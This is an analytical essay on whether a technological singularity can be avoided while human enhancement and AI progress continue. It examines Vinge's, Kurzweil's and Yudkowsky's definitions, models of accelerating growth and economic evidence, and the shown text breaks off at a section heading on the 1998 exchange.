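# Whether a Technological Singularity Can Be Avoided While Human Enhancement and AI Progress Continue

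## What would count as a singularity, and what would count as avoiding it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or short period, at which technology changes so fast, or produces minds so capable, that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. In most versions of the idea, these minds are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but in some they are people made much more intelligent by drugs, genetic changes or brain implants. Writers disagree about whether anything like this will happen, when it might happen, and whether to welcome it. They also disagree about what the word means, which affects whether people could avoid a singularity while they go on enhancing themselves and improving AI, because the same future can count as avoiding a singularity under one definition and as a singularity under another.

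### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers credit the remark to von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of them made it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back further, to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

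The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, gave the word its modern use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) expanded the column into *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, whose abstract asks, "Is such progress avoidable?" The paper distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's. He held that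 ordinary progress, however fast, would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs, and that the creation of superhuman minds is what makes a singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his description of a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates this period to the mid-2040s, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

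### Three schools and nine senses

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, sorted them into three schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
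| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can forecast with fair precision when key technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
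| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than the smartest existing humans could apply their intelligence to making still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | On average each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims fit together. Technology speeds up its own development, and eventually people use it to alter the human brain or build a rival to it. From then on, the intelligence that produces technology is itself a product of technology. Vinge more or less believed all of this.

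The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical curve of computer hardware to 2099 to predict what machines will do then. In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky points out that if smarter-than-human AI arrives before that date, this forecast conflicts with both of the other strong claims. It contradicts the event horizon because the forecaster is trying to predict the behavior of minds that are supposed to be unpredictable. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion because progress at the speed of transistors will outpace any curve fitted to the work of human engineers. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because if the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that intelligence will then surge to the physical limits.

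The conflict over dates, though, arises only for forecasts that extend past the arrival of the first superhuman mind. A person can consistently predict when that mind will appear and deny that anyone can predict what comes next. Vinge extrapolated from hardware trends and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he also held that our models fail after that point.

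Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together, and examples are easy to find. The SF Encyclopedia entry draws on all three in one sentence, defining the singularity as a point at which computers, superintelligent AI and human intelligence amplification accelerate "off the map" into unpredictable regions. Such a definition makes it hard to say whether a singularity has been avoided. If superhuman minds appeared but behaved quite predictably, it would be unclear whether people had misdescribed the singularity or no singularity had happened.

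Three may also be too few. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine overlapping senses in the literature:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology, where better technology allows faster development of better technology
- intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, which is Yudkowsky's event horizon
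- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time

Sandberg regards accelerating change, the prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence as the three major groups of singularity definitions, which is broadly the same division as in Yudkowsky's post. He adds that any of these could be local, involving one small group, or global, involving the whole economy, and could unfold at any speed from that of computer processes to that of historical change.

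In two of the minor senses, the definition largely settles whether a singularity can be avoided. People who use the inflexion-point sense believe that technological growth follows an S-shaped curve. If they are right, a singularity is unavoidable as long as growth runs its course, because every such curve has an inflexion point. It is also rather dull, since it is only the moment when things change fastest. Yudkowsky dismissed this usage because it contains a definition and no argument. The other sense is infinite progress, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, think plausible. On that definition, almost everyone expects to avoid the singularity without trying.

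Some critics would reserve the word "singularity" for infinite progress. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a written debate with George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam accepts that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. But he says a singularity in mathematics is a divide-by-zero moment, when a value goes from finite to infinite. Being twice as smart as a human would not enable a mind to make itself infinitely smart, so he thinks people who expect only very smart machines should call them that. Dvorsky replies that nobody is claiming a leap to infinity, only that machine intelligence will reach a very high level fairly quickly. He would still retire the word too, because it describes what people don't know about the future.

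Naam has a good case about the confusion, but he is a little too strict about the mathematics. A singularity is any point where a function stops behaving well, and going to infinity is only one way that can happen. An "essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's obituary, is a textbook term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, though we don't know whether Ulam meant it in that sense. Sandberg worries about the opposite error, that readers will assume the idea requires a mathematical infinity and dismiss all of it as unphysical. A proof that nothing physical can become infinite would rule out a singularity in only one of the nine senses, and hardly anyone holds that one.

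Usage seems to be moving in Naam's direction. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of advanced AI, describes the term as inconsistent and no longer much used by people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The underlying ideas are still in use under more specific names.

### Enhancement, AI progress, superintelligence and transhumanism

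Human enhancement is the use of technology, such as drugs, genetic changes or implants, to raise human capacities above their normal range. An implant that let its wearer see infrared light would count, but spectacles that restore ordinary sight do not. Much enhancement has nothing to do with intelligence. A treatment that slowed ageing, for example, would be a very large enhancement but would leave people about as intelligent as before, although a scientist with sixty more healthy years might accomplish much more. Intelligence amplification is the kind of enhancement that uses tools or changes to the brain to make people more intelligent or more effective thinkers.

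AI progress means that AI systems become able to do more kinds of tasks, or do the same tasks better, more cheaply or more reliably. It need not bring AI any closer to general intelligence. If software for reading medical scans improved every year while all other AI research stalled, that would count as AI progress.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. This definition excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster, because it excels in only one domain, and a person slightly brighter than anyone who has ever lived, because the margin is small. Vinge's threshold, "greater than human intelligence", is lower and much vaguer. He remarked in the same 1993 paper that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If that were enough, the threshold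 had already been reached when he wrote the paper.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed mental capacity. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself and yet remain human. Whether people should pursue this is a separate question from whether a singularity, in any of the nine senses, will happen, and the answer to one doesn't by itself settle the other.

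People can expect a singularity without being optimistic about technological change, and some are optimistic without expecting one. Vinge thought a singularity was coming but was uneasy about it. He judged that the era after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities, and said he would sometimes prefer to watch from a thousand years' distance. Naam writes novels about linked minds and people who upload themselves into computers, and calls himself wildly optimistic about the future, but he expects no singularity. Kurzweil holds both views. A conservative critic of enhancement who also thinks AI is overrated can consistently reject both.

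Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is plainly an AI project. Many transhumanists want the last two for their own sake, so those who would rather not have a singularity have to ask whether some of the enhancements they want could also lead to one.

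### Inevitable, preventable, avoidable

When somebody says that the singularity "can't be stopped", it is worth finding out which of three claims they are making.

People who call a singularity inevitable may mean one of three things. They may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does, even if governments ban whole fields of research. They may mean that it is not preventable, so that people could not stop it even by giving up some enhancement or some AI progress. Or they may mean only that it is not avoidable, so that people could not stop it while human enhancement and AI progress both continue. The third claim is by far the easiest to defend. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, if it held, would show that a singularity is preventable, but not whether it is avoidable.

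Vinge is usually read as making the first claim, but his considered position looks like a conditional version of the second, that people cannot prevent a singularity if one is possible. Fisher and Severini place him among the "strong" believers in an AI-driven transformation of society, who hold that it is inevitable, rather than the "weak" ones, who hold that it is likely. In 1993, however, he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any ban. He granted that it might turn out to be impossible, for instance because brains are far more powerful computers than most people assume. The bibliography on his website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, also lists a 2007 talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

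Vinge also described a world where a singularity proves impossible. Engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves level off, and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, but would also be an end of progress. People who hope to avoid a singularity hardly have this outcome in mind, because AI progress stops too.

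The weak position, that a singularity is likely, leaves all three claims undecided. Two people who completely disagree about whether a singularity is preventable could both put its probability at 90%, one because they think no human choice could make much difference, the other because they think a few governments could easily stop it but probably won't. It is also unclear how long a singularity must be held off before it counts as avoided. A fifty-year delay might be very valuable to the people alive at the time, but nobody could ever show that a singularity had been avoided permanently.

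The hardest term to define is "pursued", as in avoiding a singularity while enhancement and AI are pursued. On one reading, it means that researchers follow all four of Vinge's routes as fast as money and talent allow, including projects whose stated aim is to build superhuman minds. A singularity would then be avoided only if superhuman intelligence were impossible to create, or so hard to create that even an all-out effort brought only gradual gains.

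On the other reading, people choose which lines of research to pursue and how fast. They might continue work on treatments for ageing and on AI for medicine and engineering, develop brain implants slowly, and not build any AI system that designs its own successors. Avoiding a singularity then depends much less on what is physically possible than on whether the permitted research can proceed without also producing such a system, and on whether everyone keeps to these choices.

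These readings can lead to different labels for the same policy, such as one that leaves out self-designing AI but continues other AI work and human enhancement. If avoidance requires full speed, this policy gives something up, so it shows at most that a singularity is preventable. If avoidance allows selection, the policy qualifies because both fields still advance. Both are legitimate uses of the word, but the second needs a limit. Otherwise, a society that kept only one chess program and one memory pill under development could claim to be pursuing AI and enhancement. A reasonable limit is that both fields must keep producing gains that people would notice and want, and that whoever proposes the policy must name what it leaves out.

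### One imagined future

Suppose that in 2090 most people live to 120 and are healthy for nearly all of that time. A cheap treatment improves their memory and attention enough that an average student does about as well as a good student did in the 2020s. AI systems design medicines, run factories and prove theorems that no mathematician could, but each works in only one field and none designs its successor. Would this count as a singularity?

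There has been no intelligence explosion, since neither the people nor the machines are using their intelligence to produce much greater intelligence. This conclusion is less safe if "narrow" systems include ones that design AI. Dvorsky, in his debate with Naam, expects the danger to come from narrow but powerful systems, and he points out that one of them could have the narrow task of creating a better AI architecture. A system that could only design AI would be as narrow as a chess program, but it could still start the loop of intelligence producing greater intelligence.

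Whether this scene counts as a singularity under the event horizon definition is less clear. If the memory treatment lifts the most gifted people along with everyone else, a handful of them are a little smarter than anyone alive in the 2020s. Read literally, that meets this school's core condition, that technology improves on human intelligence, and Vinge's list includes biological improvement of the intellect. But Vinge compared the change to the gap between humans and the lower animals, and a good memory does not open a gap like that. He would more likely have classed the whole scene as his glut of technical riches. The literal reading also implies that a modest success in education or nutrition could count as a singularity if it reached people at the very top of the range of ability.

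This future is most likely to count as a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, because that sense requires no superhuman mind. Kurzweil's 2005 description covers changes to the whole human life cycle, including death, and people who stay healthy to 120 have gone some way towards that. But the description of 2090 does not show whether change accelerated, since the same world could follow seventy years in which each advance brought the next one sooner, or seventy years in which each step took longer than the one before.

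## The singularity as accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument that technological change is speeding up and will continue to do so. Kurzweil (2001) presented it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* as a general law of evolution, with technology as the latest case. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, and the next stage comes sooner because it uses them. For example, engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips go into the computers they use to design the next ones.

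### From S-curves to 2045

Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. Another technology then takes over. He counts five so far in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

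Whether a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how quickly each successor arrives. Suppose each new kind of computer ends up ten times as powerful as the last. If a new kind arrives every ten years, computing power grows exponentially, by a factor of ten per decade. If the gaps shrink, growth is faster than exponential. If each successor takes longer to find than the last, the growth rate falls, even though each still delivers a tenfold gain. The argument therefore depends much less on the S-curves than on successors arriving on time, and the main evidence that they will is that in computing they did so for about a century.

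Kurzweil found that computing speed per dollar had grown faster than exponentially. Across the 49 machines he plotted, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His explanation is that as computers become better value, people spend more on them, and some of that money pays for further improvement.

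He also built a small mathematical model of this. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *N* the amount people spend on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people do, so

*dW/dt* = *c* × *N* × *W*

where *c* is a constant. If spending stays flat, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, knowledge grows double exponentially. (The closing formula in Kurzweil's essay is slightly off, since it simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which is slower. But his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and so does the equation he fitted to the data.)

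Kurzweil calculated from the fitted equation that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains around 2049. He dates the singularity to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him as saying that AI will do everything a human being can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date. According to Penguin's page for the book, people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by then, enhancing their intelligence a millionfold. The two multipliers may measure different things. If they measure the same thing, the unchanged date is odd, because a thousandfold difference amounts to about ten years of growth at one doubling a year.

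In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls the singularity the culmination of the merger of biological thinking with technology, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine. In his newer book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the merger happens through brain–computer interfaces that extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review).

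Human enhancement also helps sustain the acceleration. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil asks whether progress must stop speeding up once people can't think fast enough to keep pace, and he concedes that this is clearly so for unenhanced humans. He then imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster because their brains are mostly nonbiological. They do a millennium's work in a year and use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. Enhancement therefore can't be a way to avoid Kurzweil's singularity, because people upgrading themselves to keep up with machines is what he predicts. People could avoid the merger by refusing the implants, but Kurzweil expects machines to improve their own designs anyway, and the result would then look more like an intelligence explosion than like his singularity.

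### Why an exponential has no special moment

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that shortly afterwards it would turn explosive. But a plain exponential has no knee. If a quantity grows as

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ *e*^(*kt*)

then its value *s* years later is

*A*(*t* + *s*) = *e*^(*ks*) × *A*(*t*)

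which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. Shifting the curve in time only rescales it, so no date on it differs from any other.

The apparent knee in an exponential curve comes from the scale of the vertical axis. On a ten-year plot, a quantity that doubles every year seems to take off around year seven, when it is at an eighth of its final height. On a twenty-year plot with an axis tall enough to fit the curve, the bend moves to year seventeen, and year seven looks completely flat because it is at less than a thousandth of the final height.

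The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's graph in 1800, it would have appeared to show the singularity happening then, and that people a thousand years from now will see the same thing in their own graphs. Kelly concludes that the singularity is an illusion that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve.

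In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that infinity is irrelevant, but argued that the consequences of growth change along the curve. When the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. This growth looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but it had profound effects on the world.

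This is a better argument than the knee of the curve. An exponential has no special point, but it can pass a level that matters for some outside reason, such as the number of people who might use a network or the computing power of a brain. It also helps Kurzweil that rescaling an exponential only shifts it in time. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years. But he needs some such level, and it is hard to see what a billionfold or millionfold increase in intelligence corresponds to. The curve doesn't supply a reason for choosing one either. In the equation he fitted in 2001, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and about eight months in 2045, and it keeps falling after that.

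Kurzweil says in his 2005 book that growth rates will stay finite and will only look like a rupture to people without enhancements. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is consistent with Kurzweil's double exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

Some critics attribute a much wilder claim to Kurzweil. He illustrated his law by saying that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then do the same again in seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix on Michael Bess's website, continues the series as 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on, and finds that after about 27 years all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into eight hours. It attributes this absurd result to the nature of exponential trends. But if each step takes half as long as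 the last, the growth is singular rather than exponential, with infinitely many steps before year 28. Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, the fifteenth block of twenty years' progress comes after about 44 years and takes about eleven months. That may well be wrong too, but it isn't obviously absurd. Kurzweil invited the misreading by choosing an example in which the second period happens to be half as long as the first.

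### Whether change has been speeding up

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous. An economy that grows 3% every year adds more each year than the year before, so in absolute terms it keeps accelerating. In a stricter sense, growth accelerates only if the percentage rises.

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts that run from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each plots how long ago a milestone happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Kelly reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found a singularity happening now. Kurzweil replied that nobody may extend such a chart, because it only shows that acceleration has occurred.

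The chart may not show even that, because people list recent events in finer detail than ancient ones. Most of us would name the web and the printing press as turning points in history, but not a change in stone tools 300,000 years ago. If the gap between listed events is always a roughly constant share of their distance from the present, the chart will be a straight line whatever the true pace of change. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists by different authors, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, give the same line. That answers the charge that he chose events to suit his argument, but all of these authors were looking back from about the same date, so their lists could share the same bias.

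The physicist Theodore Modis merged such lists into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil also used, and then became one of his critics. Modis holds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth is logistic, meaning it follows an S-curve to a ceiling. If so, a process that has reached its apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold. Kurzweil again replies that a new S-curve starts where the old one ends. This is hard to settle from the curve alone, because a logistic fit can reveal the limit of the current method but not whether somebody will find another one. American oil production, for example, peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, much as a believer in ceilings would expect, until drillers learned to extract oil from shale and broke the old record.

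Population and output are better evidence, because they don't depend on anybody's choice of milestones. In a comment on the computer scientist Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods nearly every measure of human output has grown faster than that. Population growth went from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano was correcting Felten's claim that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially.

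| Growth per year | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | Human population at an early stage |
| 0.1% | 690 years | Human population later on |
| 1% | 70 years | Human population in recent times |
| 3% | 23 years | World output in recent decades |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive economic growth |
| 60% | 18 months | Computer speed and capacity under Moore's law, on Felten's figures |

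In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of this history. According to Ord, Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. The explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming and tools allow more people to live. Taken literally, Kremer's equations produce singular growth.

The loop broke in the twentieth century. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people had fewer children as they became richer. The acceleration was real and very old, but for population at least, it had strictly speaking stopped decades before Kurzweil wrote his book.

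Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers behind it. Keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The economist Charles Jones had built this effect into a growth model in 1995, which Ord writes as

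*dA/dt* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and *β* is above zero because the easy ideas are found first. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model can't sustain even exponential growth. Technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises by *n* per cent a year, technology grows by *λn*/*β* per cent a year.

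Kurzweil's model amounts to setting *β* to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. He considers this conservative because he thinks independent innovations multiply one another's effects. The chip figures are evidence against this assumption but not against his curve, since the industry kept the curve smooth by hiring more and more people. He would presumably answer that the growing effort is part of his law, and he does point out that computing went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in revenue. But an industry can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely, even if it can for a century, because eventually everybody who could work on chips is already doing so.

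### Explosive economic growth

Economists usually call their version of the singularity explosive growth. A common threshold is world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 3% is a third larger after a decade, while one growing at 30% is nearly fourteen times as large after a decade and about 700 times as large after 25 years. Growth at a constant 30% is still exponential, so the singularity would be the jump from 3% to 30%. By Christiano's figures, the growth rate of population has risen tenfold three times before, though each rise took a very long time.

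Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which economic growth rises sharply, and looks for signs that it is approaching. In his view, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can substitute for other inputs. If substitution is easy enough, firms use more and more information capital as it gets cheaper, and capital takes a growing share of income. If substitution is hard, the work computers can't do limits growth, and cheaper computing adds less and less.

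*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical run of an economic model. Labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, so firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by 1.25% when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Any elasticity above 1 counts as easy substitution. Under these assumptions, economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

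If the world were on this path, productivity growth should already be rising, for example, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital should be heading towards 100%. Nordhaus ran six such tests, and in four of them the best estimates had the opposite sign to the one expected. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post summarising his paper, reports that productivity growth was slowing and that he concluded the singularity would not arrive before 2100.

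I think these results are decent evidence that no economic singularity was under way when Nordhaus ran the tests, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. He published the final version in 2021, so his data predate the current generation of AI systems. The tests are also designed to detect a gradual approach. If AI systems can replace few workers until they suddenly can replace most, capital's share of income would give little warning.

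The newest models restore the feedback loop that broke in the twentieth century. Ord discusses several that start from Jones's equation and replace the human researchers with AI systems, whose numbers don't depend on birth rates. Ideas still get harder to find, but the supply of researchers can now grow along with the technology, and for some values of *λ* and *β* growth becomes faster than exponential again. Ord expects any such process to hit a limit eventually, though perhaps only after capabilities have risen by many orders of magnitude. However, these models describe AI research, not world output. Better AI wouldn't make the economy grow by 30% a year unless people could also build the power stations, factories and laboratories to make use of it at roughly the same pace.

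### Avoiding acceleration

On the weak reading, which is the core claim in MIRI's post, accelerating change means only that technological change feeds on itself. People could hardly avoid this while improving AI and themselves, because better tools and more capable researchers lead to further change. But they would also have little reason to avoid it. By this standard, a singularity was already under way when printers were selling books on how to build machines. Fast change can hurt people, for instance when a trade disappears before its workers can learn another, but such harms vary in severity, and a government can slow one technology without stopping the whole process.

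The strong reading, that change follows a smooth curve to a predictable date, is far easier to defeat. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as treating the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and Fisher and Severini trace how he came to extend the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and to call the singularity our destiny. But a long trend isn't proof. Any lasting slowdown would break this one, and it wouldn't have to be an attempt to prevent a singularity. Parents in the twentieth century ended an acceleration that had lasted for most of human history simply by having smaller families.

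A slowdown like this is compatible with progress in both fields. If a measure of AI capability rose by ten points every year, users would keep noticing the gains, but the growth rate would fall from 10% when the score was 100 to 1% when it reached 1,000. The same is true of a treatment that added a healthy year to people's lives every decade. So a singularity in the strong sense is avoidable, not merely preventable.

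Slowing growth on purpose might achieve less than expected. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate rises only because spending rises. If spending had stopped growing in 2000, his double exponential would have become a plain exponential with a doubling time of a little over a year. By his equation, $1,000 would then buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2068 instead of 2049.

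## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the arrival of greater-than-human minds. Because he did not define it by a rate of growth, a slowdown in computing might postpone it but would not count as avoiding it.

The idea began partly as a practical problem for science fiction writers. Vinge recalled that those who tried to predict technology in detail had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". By 1993, even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond this wall, where once only galactic ones had.

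Vinge compared the arrival of new minds, which he expected to make old models fail, to the rise of humans above the lower animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries out every change on living creatures. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would open another gap of that size. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge added that progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't happen without smarter-than-human minds.

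### Superhuman minds and failed forecasts

A mind far better than any scientist at everything could exist without making the future much harder to predict. Its owners might ask it only to prevent cancer, and it might do exactly that. No doctor could predict the treatments beforehand, and perhaps none could follow how they work. But actuaries could calculate most of the consequences in advance, such as how many more people would live past eighty and what their pensions would cost.

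Prediction can also fail when no greater intelligence is involved. In 1519 the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, met a few hundred Spaniards who were no more intelligent than they were. Within two years, war and smallpox had destroyed the city, and very little that its rulers knew had prepared them.

Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. By that standard, the cancer case is a singularity and the fall of Tenochtitlan is not. He mostly kept to this view. In a 1998 reply, he reduced his idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". On this wording, the failure of understanding is a prediction about superhuman minds, and it could turn out to be wrong even if a singularity had happened. But Vinge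 never fully separated superhumanity from the limit on prediction. In the same reply, he said that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey, by analogy with places in physics where a simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it.

### Faster minds and different minds

How badly prediction fails depends on what kind of superhuman mind arrives. Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it thinks like a person but faster. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, a year of your planning would take about 32 seconds of their time, so you would probably find a way out.

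A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in more than speed. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind running at a million times normal speed. It would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but he doubted that it would reach a single human insight in that time. He allowed that a dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired before being sped up, which suggests that the difference lies in how a mind is organised. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993) speculated that strongly superhuman minds could communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and might even copy and merge parts of themselves.

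Weak superhumanity threatens prediction much less. A clear case would be a sped-up whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks as that brain did. Vinge said such people "would not become much greater within themselves", although outsiders would see a form of superhumanity. Outsiders would know a good deal about what the emulated people wanted, since they would want the kinds of things that people want. A sped-up chemist would still have to wait for slow reactions to finish. Outsiders would always learn of developments late, but they would rarely find them baffling.

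This is a problem for Vinge's argument. His evolutionary analogy is about how fast minds can run trials, so it supports at most the claim that progress would be too fast for us to follow. To show that we couldn't understand the progress even if it paused, he needs strong superhumanity. He compares that case with dogs and goldfish but doesn't explain what we would be unable to grasp. He acknowledged this limit, writing of what comes after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

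### What a chess player can predict

The event horizon school's strong claim is that only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do. Chess shows that this is only partly right. A club player facing the world champion can predict that she will lose, but she can't predict the champion's moves. If she could, she would play just as well herself, because she could work out what the champion would do in her position and do it.

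The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on her confidence. If the champion's rating is *d* points higher than hers, the champion's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a champion rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and one rated 800 points above has an expected score of 0.99. As the gap widens, the champion's moves become harder for the opponent to follow, but the result becomes easier to predict. Greater intelligence on one side can therefore make an outcome more certain.

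Her forecast works because she knows the rules, roughly how much stronger her opponent is and, above all, what her opponent is trying to do. A passer-by who didn't realise that the champion was letting a child win would predict the wrong result. People know some of the rules that constrain a superhuman mind, such as the laws of physics, but they may not know its goal. If they do know the goal, and nothing can stop the mind from pursuing it, they can predict that the mind will succeed.

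They still can't predict the method, which matters more in life than in chess, where a surprising sacrifice hurts nobody. In the cancer example, the actuaries assume, without saying so, that patients would agree to the treatment. Knowing only that the mind aims to prevent cancer doesn't guarantee that they would.

### The 1998 exchange

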